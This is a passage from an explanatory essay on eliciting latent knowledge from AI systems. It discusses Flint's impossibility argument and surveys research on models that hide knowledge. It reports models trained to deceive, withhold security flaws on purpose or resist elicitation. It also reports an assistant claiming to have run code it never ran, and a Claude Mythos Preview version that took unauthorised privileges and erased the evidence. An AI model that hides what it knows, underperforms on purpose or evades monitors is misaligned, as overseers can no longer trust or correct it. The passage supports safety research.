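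Flint agreed that perfect accuracy is not a reasonable demand, and suggested training several reporters and accepting a "yes" only when they all give it. Reporters that are each 99 percent reliable might then be 99.9 percent reliable together. This works only if their mistakes are independent, so he proposed giving them different sensors, such as cameras, microphones and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Someone pointed out in reply that no two sets of sensor data are completely different, and that one can construct endlessly many different reporters that are each 99 percent reliable and still only 99 percent reliable together.

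The mirrored dog shows why extra sensors might not help. A reporter using X-rays of the dog and one using recordings of its heartbeat would both find a body in working order. If both reporters had learned the word "healthy" from the same people, who knew nothing of mirror-image molecules, the reporters could easily make the same mistake.

Another participant suggested letting the reporter become less confident the further it goes from the original examples. The paradox then disappears, because it came from treating the reporter's guesses as if they were as reliable as human labels. The reporter would still go beyond its training data, but it would eventually become too unsure for the process to reach every case.

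#### Progress that leads nowhere

Even an endless series of correct steps might not cover all the cases. Flint's second example is a reporter that has to decide whether Hungarian essays are about astrology, using the internal computation of a model that translates them into English. Suppose the easy set contains only simply written essays of up to 100,000 characters. A commenter proposed a trivial way to improve on any reporter, which is to delete a blank space at the end of an essay and then ask the old reporter. The first round lets the reporter classify some essays of 100,001 characters that end in a blank, the second adds some of 100,002 characters that end in two blanks, and so on. Every round adds new cases without introducing mistakes. Yet after infinitely many rounds, the reporter has learned only to ignore blank spaces at the end, and it still can't classify an essay of 100,001 characters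 that ends in a full stop.

Flint replied that he might have to require more of each round, such as settling a fixed share of the remaining cases. If each round settled 10 percent of them, about 0.5 percent would be left after 50 rounds. But he called this a much stronger requirement, and there is no obvious reason why a method that extends concepts a little way, as a narrow solution might, would meet it.

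If the number of cases is finite, gaining one per round eventually covers them all, but it could take far too long. With 500 on-off controls, the process would need around 10¹⁵⁰ rounds. The commenter who gave the 20-control example estimated that the universe could have performed about 10¹²⁰ operations so far. Flint answered that it would be troubling enough if the process could work in principle. That is reasonable for someone looking for an impossibility proof, but it gives developers no reason to expect that a narrow reporter would become an ambitious one in practice.

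#### The same data with different right answers

The commenter who thought of the blank spaces would have left repetition out of the argument. The argument needs only two possible situations with identical training data but different right answers to some later case. A reporter that must never wrongly answer "yes" has to answer "no" to that case in both situations, so no method can fully extend every concept from limited data.

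Flint objected that by this reasoning nobody could learn anything from examples. A set of labelled pictures of cats and dogs always fits some other distinction too, yet classifiers learn the intended one, and people often grasp each other's concepts after a few examples. But a classifier of cats and dogs isn't guaranteed never to be wrong, and Flint identifies that guarantee as the difference between his problem and ordinary learning. The commenter's argument therefore seems sound, and it establishes much of what Flint wanted to prove more briefly.

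It also shows what is right in the claim that Miles reports. If the two situations differ in whether the thief took the diamond, a method that can look inside the predictor may be able to tell them apart. But if they differ only in whether the owner would still call the dust a diamond, the vault, the predictor and all the labels could be exactly the same in both. The answer would then have to come from knowledge of the owner, perhaps from what she wanted the diamond for.

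### Knowing when to stop

Flint doubts that we could keep values out of the problem by building a reporter that goes only a little beyond its training data. He argues that a system would have to know a lot about his values to tell whether some event would lead him to revise his concepts, because he has most reason to revise a concept when it no longer serves his goals.

A commenter asked why a reporter couldn't answer the easy questions and a few of the hard ones without setting off an endless process. Flint replied that this means giving up one of three things:

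- that the question has a true answer in every case, without which it is unclear what a safety guarantee would mean;
- that the reporter always goes beyond the easy set, without which it could just memorise the training data;
- that the reporter never wrongly says "yes", without which it could answer at random.

The commenter chose to give up the first only in part. The question can have a true answer in many cases but not all. A reporter could then recognise the easy cases, solve some of the hard but clear ones, and answer "ambiguous" to the rest. An AI searching for a plan that gets a clear "yes" could still find one that keeps the diamond safe. Similarly, people can aim for a future in which nobody is burning in a volcano without being able to say, for every possible arrangement of molecules, whether it is a person. This fits ARC's view that an unclear case is a warning.

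The reporter must still recognise that a case is ambiguous. Another participant suggested that the easy set might contain enough information for this, and Flint replied with the example of the mirrored dog. He agreed that it would be good for a reporter to refuse to judge any mirrored object, but thought such a reporter would be hard to build without knowing a lot about our values. The developers could add a rule about mirroring, but the next dangerous transformation would need another rule. The other participant replied that around any set of training cases there should be a region that is definitely not too far away, including at least whatever follows logically from those cases, and that the process could stop there.

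A reporter can stay inside such a region with little knowledge of values if people will accept unnecessary refusals. One that refused to judge anything mirrored would prevent the fatal operation, but would also reject plans that only mirrored a diamond. It wouldn't need to know which refusal mattered. Knowing more about values would help it refuse less often, which could matter a lot. Flint notes that people who rule out all very sophisticated plans would fall behind those who take more risks.

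### Leaving the strange cases to people

Flint's reporter must never wrongly say "yes", but ARC's may when the predictor itself is mistaken. If developers added such an answer to their data, they would train the next reporter on an error. Flint accounts for this by letting the method be limited to questions such as "If the predictor is perfectly accurate in this case, is the diamond in the vault?" But a correct "yes" to that question doesn't establish that the diamond is there, so the developers still couldn't add it to their data as a fact about the vault.

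ARC's reporter could also call the mirrored dog healthy without failing at narrow elicitation, if people who knew all the facts would disagree about whether the word applied. The owner would then have to ask something else. She wouldn't think to ask whether the dog could digest its food, but she might well ask whether it would be alive in a month, and the answer is clearly "no". Flint accepts that ordinary questions would expose the plan if people thought to ask them.

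The owner's values then determine what she asks, and the reporter doesn't need to share them. This is workable for a single operation on a dog, but less secure when an AI searches through a vast number of plans, because one of them may ruin something she never thought to ask about, such as the dog's ability to recognise her.

Flint thinks that even after an impossibility proof, people could study a model piece by piece and learn from it, revising their own concepts as they went. He also imagines a human mind, emulated on a computer, doing this work for the rest of us. If a change in our understanding of physics left it unclear what a diamond was, the emulated person could study the model, decide on the most reasonable way to extend the word, and tell us whether the vault still held one. We would trust the answer because that person shared our values. ARC's plan to leave hard questions to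 people's later selves relies on the same kind of trust. Flint's argument therefore counts mainly against a reporter that would extend our concepts for us, which ARC had not asked for.

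## What experiments on language models show

Flint and his commenters argued about hypothetical reporters, but researchers have also run many experiments on language models that know things they don't report. A close test of ARC's problem would use a narrow question, a model that demonstrably knows the answer, and trainers who can't check it. The last condition is hard to meet because researchers need the answer to score the results, so they usually withhold it only from whatever trains the reporter.

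Two projects from 2023 set the pattern for later experiments. Roger and colleagues built benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering, which were text versions of the SmartVault. A method has to separate cases where something happened from cases where the measurements only make it look that way. Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models to answer wrongly whenever a certain cue appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, could often recover the right answer anyway.

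According to *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), the information in many such test models is too easy to elicit. If a few rounds of questioning are enough to elicit it, success is weak evidence that the same method would work on a more capable model.

### Models that keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a fact while denying they know it.

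| What the model knows | How it uses the fact | Evidence that it knows |
|---|---|---|
| A secret word, such as "gold" | Gives hints about the word without saying it | Asked for hints about any word it likes, it chooses the secret one |
| An instruction in Base64, a way of encoding text | Obeys the instruction, for example by replying in Polish | It obeys new encoded instructions |
| The user's gender | Gives advice that suits a man or a woman | It picks the suitable answer when the question doesn't reveal the gender |

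On these checks, the models did about as well as ordinary models that had the secret in their prompt. They therefore meet ARC's informal standard for knowledge, and "What is the secret word?" is a narrow question.

A smaller language model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess each secret from a single exchange. The most effective method was to write the first words of the secret-keeping model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let that model continue. This succeeded more than 90 percent of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Almost nothing worked for the secret word, though results improved when the researchers also asked for it in another language, apparently because training had suppressed the English word more than the underlying knowledge.

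Methods that read the model's activations helped less. A model can refuse to name its secret without using the secret, so its activations during a refusal may contain no trace of it. This problem is less likely in the vault, because the predictor has to account for the fake diamond to predict the picture correctly.

Artificial secrets can also make a method look better than it is. In an earlier draft of the study, training left such a strong bias in the secret-word model's activations that reading them seemed unrealistically effective. The researchers corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

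These secret-keeping models differ from ARC's human simulator in that they have an answer available but habitually deny it, and an unusual prompt can get around the habit. A human simulator isn't holding an answer back, so starting its sentence would probably just produce the same conclusion in different words.

### Political censorship as a test

Secrets that researchers plant in a model may be easier to find than anything a model hides in practice. For *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues therefore studied Chinese models that developers had trained to censor politically sensitive topics, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. On these topics, the models often refuse to answer, change the subject or state falsehoods, but they occasionally answer correctly.

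The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 subjects, picked 100 that the model Qwen3-32B answered especially badly, and kept 90 of those for the final test. To establish the right answers, they had an uncensored model answer each question 20 times, extracted facts from its responses, dropped any fact that appeared fewer than three times, and had a different model check the rest. This left more than 1,500 facts. They then asked the censored models each question ten times, and counted a fact as recovered if the ten responses stated it more often than they contradicted it.

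Ordinary questioning recovered 26 percent of the facts from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the smaller of the two main models. After further training on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, questioning recovered 73 percent. That training contained nothing about the censored subjects, so the additional facts must have come from what the model already knew.

Filling the prompt with 16 truthful answers to other questions also worked well, as did having the model continue a document that quotes an "unbiased AI". Neither method requires training, and both greatly improved the answers of three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. All three had started with honesty scores below 30 out of 100.

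No method eliminated false responses. For narrow elicitation, this matters more than the share of facts recovered, because a narrow reporter may leave things out but must not say what it knows to be false. But some of the remaining false responses may be ordinary mistakes.

Part of the improvement came from weakening the censorship rather than from encouraging honesty. Training on ordinary chat data also helped, as did filling the prompt with answers to random questions. As with the secret-keepers, the right answer was already in the model and came out once the censorship broke down.

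The censored models were also good at recognising their own falsehoods. When the researchers showed a censored model one of its own answers as if another model had written it, it classified the answer nearly as well as an uncensored model did. Asking for a confession was less reliable, and the smaller model confessed to inaccuracy more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

A false answer alone doesn't show whether a model is hiding the truth or never knew it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a forensic test in which investigators show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and look for a stronger reaction to the true one. The method gives the model a question with several possible answers and uses the model's internal states to identify which one it recognises as correct.

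Across eight models, the method found the recognised answer with a balanced accuracy of 70 to 87 percent. For questions the models didn't know, it was 28 to 40 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Recognition stayed high when a model hid a known answer, but fell to the level of an unknown question after researchers removed the knowledge from the model. ARC had no general test of whether a model knows something, and this method is a step towards one. It can only find an answer that is already among the options, but "yes" and "no" are enough options for many narrow questions.

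### When the trainers don't have the answers

The experiment on censorship simulates an overseer's ignorance by keeping the facts out of training, since anyone can look up what happened in Tiananmen Square. Finke and colleagues instead created a real gap in ability by using a weak model to oversee a stronger one. The task is to find the security flaw in a short piece of code. The strong model originally found 71 percent of a set of hard flaws, and the overseer found 8 percent. The researchers then trained the strong model to report easy flaws and withhold hard ones. It still usually named the hard flaws in its private reasoning, which is unusually direct evidence that it knew about them.

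The researchers also tested an older kind of model, which hides its ability unless the prompt contains a password. It reported about 1 percent of the hard flaws at first, and 61 percent after two small training steps on the overseer's attempts at hard cases. Those attempts were mostly wrong, so they can't have taught the model where the flaws were. They probably just disrupted the withholding. The same training recovered only 8 percent from the researchers' own model, which they had trained to resist such methods.

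Removing a habit is not enough to fix a reporter that doesn't yet use the model's knowledge. One approach, unsupervised elicitation, searches the model for something that behaves like truth, without using any correct answers. For example, contrast-consistent search gives the model each statement twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". It then looks for a direction in the activations along which the two versions get confident and opposite scores. Another approach, easy-to-hard generalisation, trains on easy questions with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that the result carries over to hard ones.

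Both approaches have done well on standard tests. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Anthropic, argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that these tests are too easy. In real use, something other than truth may stand out more to the model, nearly all the training examples may have the same answer, and some questions may have no definite answer. They built datasets for each difficulty, and no technique they tested performed reliably well on any of the three.

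For the first difficulty, the methods had to pick which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct. The researchers altered a randomly chosen solution, whether or not it was the correct one.

| What the researchers changed | Typical effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| A character in the prompt agrees with the solution | Fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods |
| The solution has extra punctuation | Changed by less than 5 points for most methods |
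| The solution is in the past or future tense | Changed by less than 2 points for most methods |

A character's opinion is a small-scale example of what a human simulator reports. It can also pass the test of contrast-consistent search, since someone who agrees with a statement disagrees with its opposite. In a test of whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method gave answers that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. The exception was a method that combined many directions in the activations, but this did not help on a similar test with online comments.

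The second test was to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen malicious command as more likely to be malicious than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. When at least 99 percent of the training examples were safe, only easy-to-hard generalisation exceeded 0.75. It scored 0.87 with a model of 70 billion parameters but 0.67 with one of 8 billion. It had an advantage because it never uses those training examples.

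The third test concerns the edge of the narrow problem. The researchers mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, which facts cannot settle. A good method should be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics, much as one of Flint's commenters wanted a reporter to answer "ambiguous" in unclear cases. The methods were about equally confident about both. The researchers' post on the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), adds that one method classified every politically liberal answer as correct.

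Apart from the value judgements, these are narrow questions. The set-up resembles ARC's in that the methods had no correct answers for the task during training. The researchers could see the failures only because they had kept the answers for scoring. Canavan and colleagues warn that in real use, a failure could go unnoticed until it caused a catastrophe. The 2026 impossibility theorem left open the hope that developers could find honest answers by looking inside a model. These results weaken that hope, because several of the failed methods do look inside. The tests did not cover methods that retrain the model itself, and those might do better.

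Harris and colleagues retrain the model and tell it how reliable the feedback is. In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Rejecting a wrong answer always earned it 1 point, but accepting a wrong answer earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was, which each prompt stated. The researchers then asked the model to answer for an evaluator who could not be swayed at all, a case absent from its training.

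The model then accepted 22 percent of wrong answers on average, compared with 48 percent after the same training without descriptions of the evaluator. Overall accuracy was 74 percent, up from 52 percent without the descriptions. But only six of the nine training runs worked, and in the other three the model still tended to agree with the user.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on politically slanted articles, each labeled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. It was even-handed in 65 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent when the labels were left out. Before this training, the model was even-handed in 82 percent of cases, so the method offset only part of the harm.

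The sums are narrow questions that both the model and its trainers can answer, and even-handedness is not a plain fact. Still, the method is meant to make a model do what ARC's reporter has to do, which is to behave well under a better evaluator than any in training. It teaches the model to answer as a described evaluator would want, so its success depends on what the model takes a perfect evaluator to be, which the sums barely test.

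### Models that read another model's activations

ARC's reporter uses the predictor's internal computation, and several groups have trained something similar for language models. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. They used about a million training examples, and had the correct answer for each one. The oracle answered questions about the other model's hidden instructions, answered yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicted the words just before or after the point where the activations came from.

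They then tested the oracles on secret-keeping models of the kind Cywiński and colleagues had created. The oracles had never seen activations from models trained this way. They identified the encoded instruction with 59 percent accuracy, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier method that reads activations. They identified the secret word with 21 percent accuracy, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method. On two of the three kinds of secret, the oracles did at least as well as the best method that uses only prompts.

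An oracle could do well on many of its training questions by reconstructing the original text from the activations and answering as any reader of that text would, without learning to report what the other model believes. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as a reason such oracles are hard to evaluate. An oracle that took this shortcut would closely resemble ARC's human simulator.

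Karvonen and colleagues ran a test in which this shortcut couldn't work, because the text didn't contain the answer. They trained models on invented biographies of 100 people, then gave the models only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for the person's favourite food. Oracles for three open models were right about 14 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent without oracle training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35 percent of the time. The models trained on the biographies got more than 80 percent right when asked open-ended questions directly. The knowledge may not have been in the activations at the point when the oracles read them, since the models did little better than chance when asked the same things as yes-or-no questions.

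The oracles also often guess wrong, and their training doesn't teach them to express doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites tests on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check.

A method from Anthropic doesn't need correct answers for training. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both are trained to bring the rebuilt activation closer to the original. People don't label the descriptions, so the describing model has no human verdicts to imitate at this stage of training.

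The training doesn't reward truth either, and the descriptions often include false details. Given a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur at neighbouring words are more likely to be true. In one test, the researchers edited a description so that a poem's planned rhyme changed from "rabbit" to "mouse", rebuilt the activation and used the difference to steer the model. The poem's ending changed in about half the attempts, so the descriptions have some connection to what the model does next.

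The researchers also wanted to know whether a model suspected it was being tested when it hadn't said so. Nobody can observe the model's beliefs directly, so they had no correct answer to compare the descriptions with. Instead, they checked that the descriptions mentioned such suspicions more often in tests than in real conversations, and less often after they made the tests more realistic. This is reasonable indirect evidence, but a describing model that had only learned which texts look like tests could pass the same checks.

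#### Knowledge the model can't state

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports the closest test of latent knowledge so far. Bazzani and Mossing chose facts that could help a model predict the next word but that its training had probably not taught it to report: a blogger's age group, the period when a book was written, and the native language of someone writing an essay in English. Questions about these facts are narrow and have recorded answers, which nobody used to train the describing model.

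In one experiment, the model Qwen3-8B received each question in 32 different wordings, along with either a text or descriptions of a few of its own activations from reading that text. For almost every wording, it answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the text. Something in its activations apparently tracked the relevant facts better than its answers from the text did. However, the model that wrote the descriptions is also a language model and may have contributed some of the inference.

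Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone. So a better reader could infer the facts that Qwen3-8B could not report, but the vault's owner has no better reader to consult.

Bazzani and Mossing found that longer training didn't always help. Scores on the period of a book improved early on and then declined, even as the rebuilt activations kept getting more accurate. A description that repeats the text may help to rebuild an activation, but it gives an auditor no new information. They also tried rewarding true claims and penalising false ones where a judge could check them against the text. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. Doing it only briefly at the end worked better and made the checkable claims considerably more accurate. This kind of reward can't directly correct claims that the judge can't check, which matter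 most for ARC's problem.

In another test, the researchers asked one model to work out why a second model had made a mistake, using a description of the second model's activations. The second model saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. If it chose the wrong option, the researchers removed the mark and asked again to find out whether the mark had caused the error. Performance on this test stopped improving early, and better versions of the method didn't help. This may be because activations contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

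### Asking a model about its own behaviour

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gets correct labels differently, by asking about things that developers can check by running the model again. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a third role, the "observer", alongside the user and the assistant. The observer uses the same network as the assistant, but its training rewards only accurate answers about what the assistant does.

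In some training examples, the observer predicted a feature of the assistant's reply before the assistant wrote it. The researchers obtained the right answer by sampling five replies. In other examples, they secretly told the assistant to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer had to explain the reply without seeing the instruction. The researchers tested the observer on less innocent behaviour: whether the assistant had changed its moral judgement to please a user, answered a science question differently because the context was dangerous, or claimed to have run code that it never ran.

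| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| The same training applied to the assistant, without a separate role | 0.877 |
| General honesty training | 0.864 |
| A more capable model reading the conversation | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |

The observer's success on kinds of behaviour it had not trained on is encouraging, because a reporter also has to stay honest in cases outside its training examples. The researchers attribute part of the result to the network that the observer shares with the assistant. Two larger models trained on the same data, but with a different network, scored only 0.684 and 0.647. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of sharing a network, because a capable outside model without this training scored 0.828.

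The result also depends on the form of the answer. The scores in the table come from the probabilities that a model gives to fixed answers. When the observer instead reasoned first and then stated a probability, it scored 0.823, about the same as an outside model that did likewise. One of the tests had only 40 cases, and the main experiment used a single model.

Most of these questions are narrow, but whether the model knows the answers is less clear. The observer may predict the assistant's tendencies well without access to anything the assistant represents about itself. The researchers raise this possibility and say their results don't settle it. The training method also relies on repeating an event under different conditions. Developers can ask a model the same question again without the pressure from the user, but the vault's owner can't rerun a robbery to record it with better cameras.

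### Questions without an answer key

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers knew the answers and the concepts were human ones. Terms such as "gold", "female" and "memory leak" appear many times in the human writing used to train language models, so a model could easily have learned concepts close to ours. A method can retrieve a secret word without handling the differences in ontology that worried ARC, so its success is little evidence that it could handle them.

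Failures in these experiments are more informative than successes. Picking the right solution to a school maths problem involves no strange concepts, so a method that instead picks the opinion of a character in the prompt is failing at an easy version of narrow elicitation. It is unlikely to do better when the model's concepts also differ from ours.

Activations may also contain things that have no short description in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reconstructed activations from descriptions of them, and the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation. The rest may include unimportant detail, information lost because the method is still imperfect, and concepts for which people have no words, but this figure doesn't distinguish between them.

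Researchers learned something new from a few results. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English, and descriptions of the activations suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. Bazzani and Mossing recount another case, in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview gained privileges it shouldn't have had and then removed the evidence. The descriptions presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. People could confirm the first finding by inspecting the data, but the motive in the second case is much harder to confirm.

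The experiments barely test the ambitious demands. The political value judgements test whether a method can identify questions that have no factual answer, but not whether it can extend a concept sensibly to a new case. The observer can often detect when a user has swayed the assistant, but this doesn't show that it could warn a user about an assistant's influence. None of the tests requires a reporter to judge how good a future would be or to report everything a model knows.

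These tests also omit the search through plans that makes the vault dangerous, since nothing in them looks for cases that the reporter gets wrong. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* recommends against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer.
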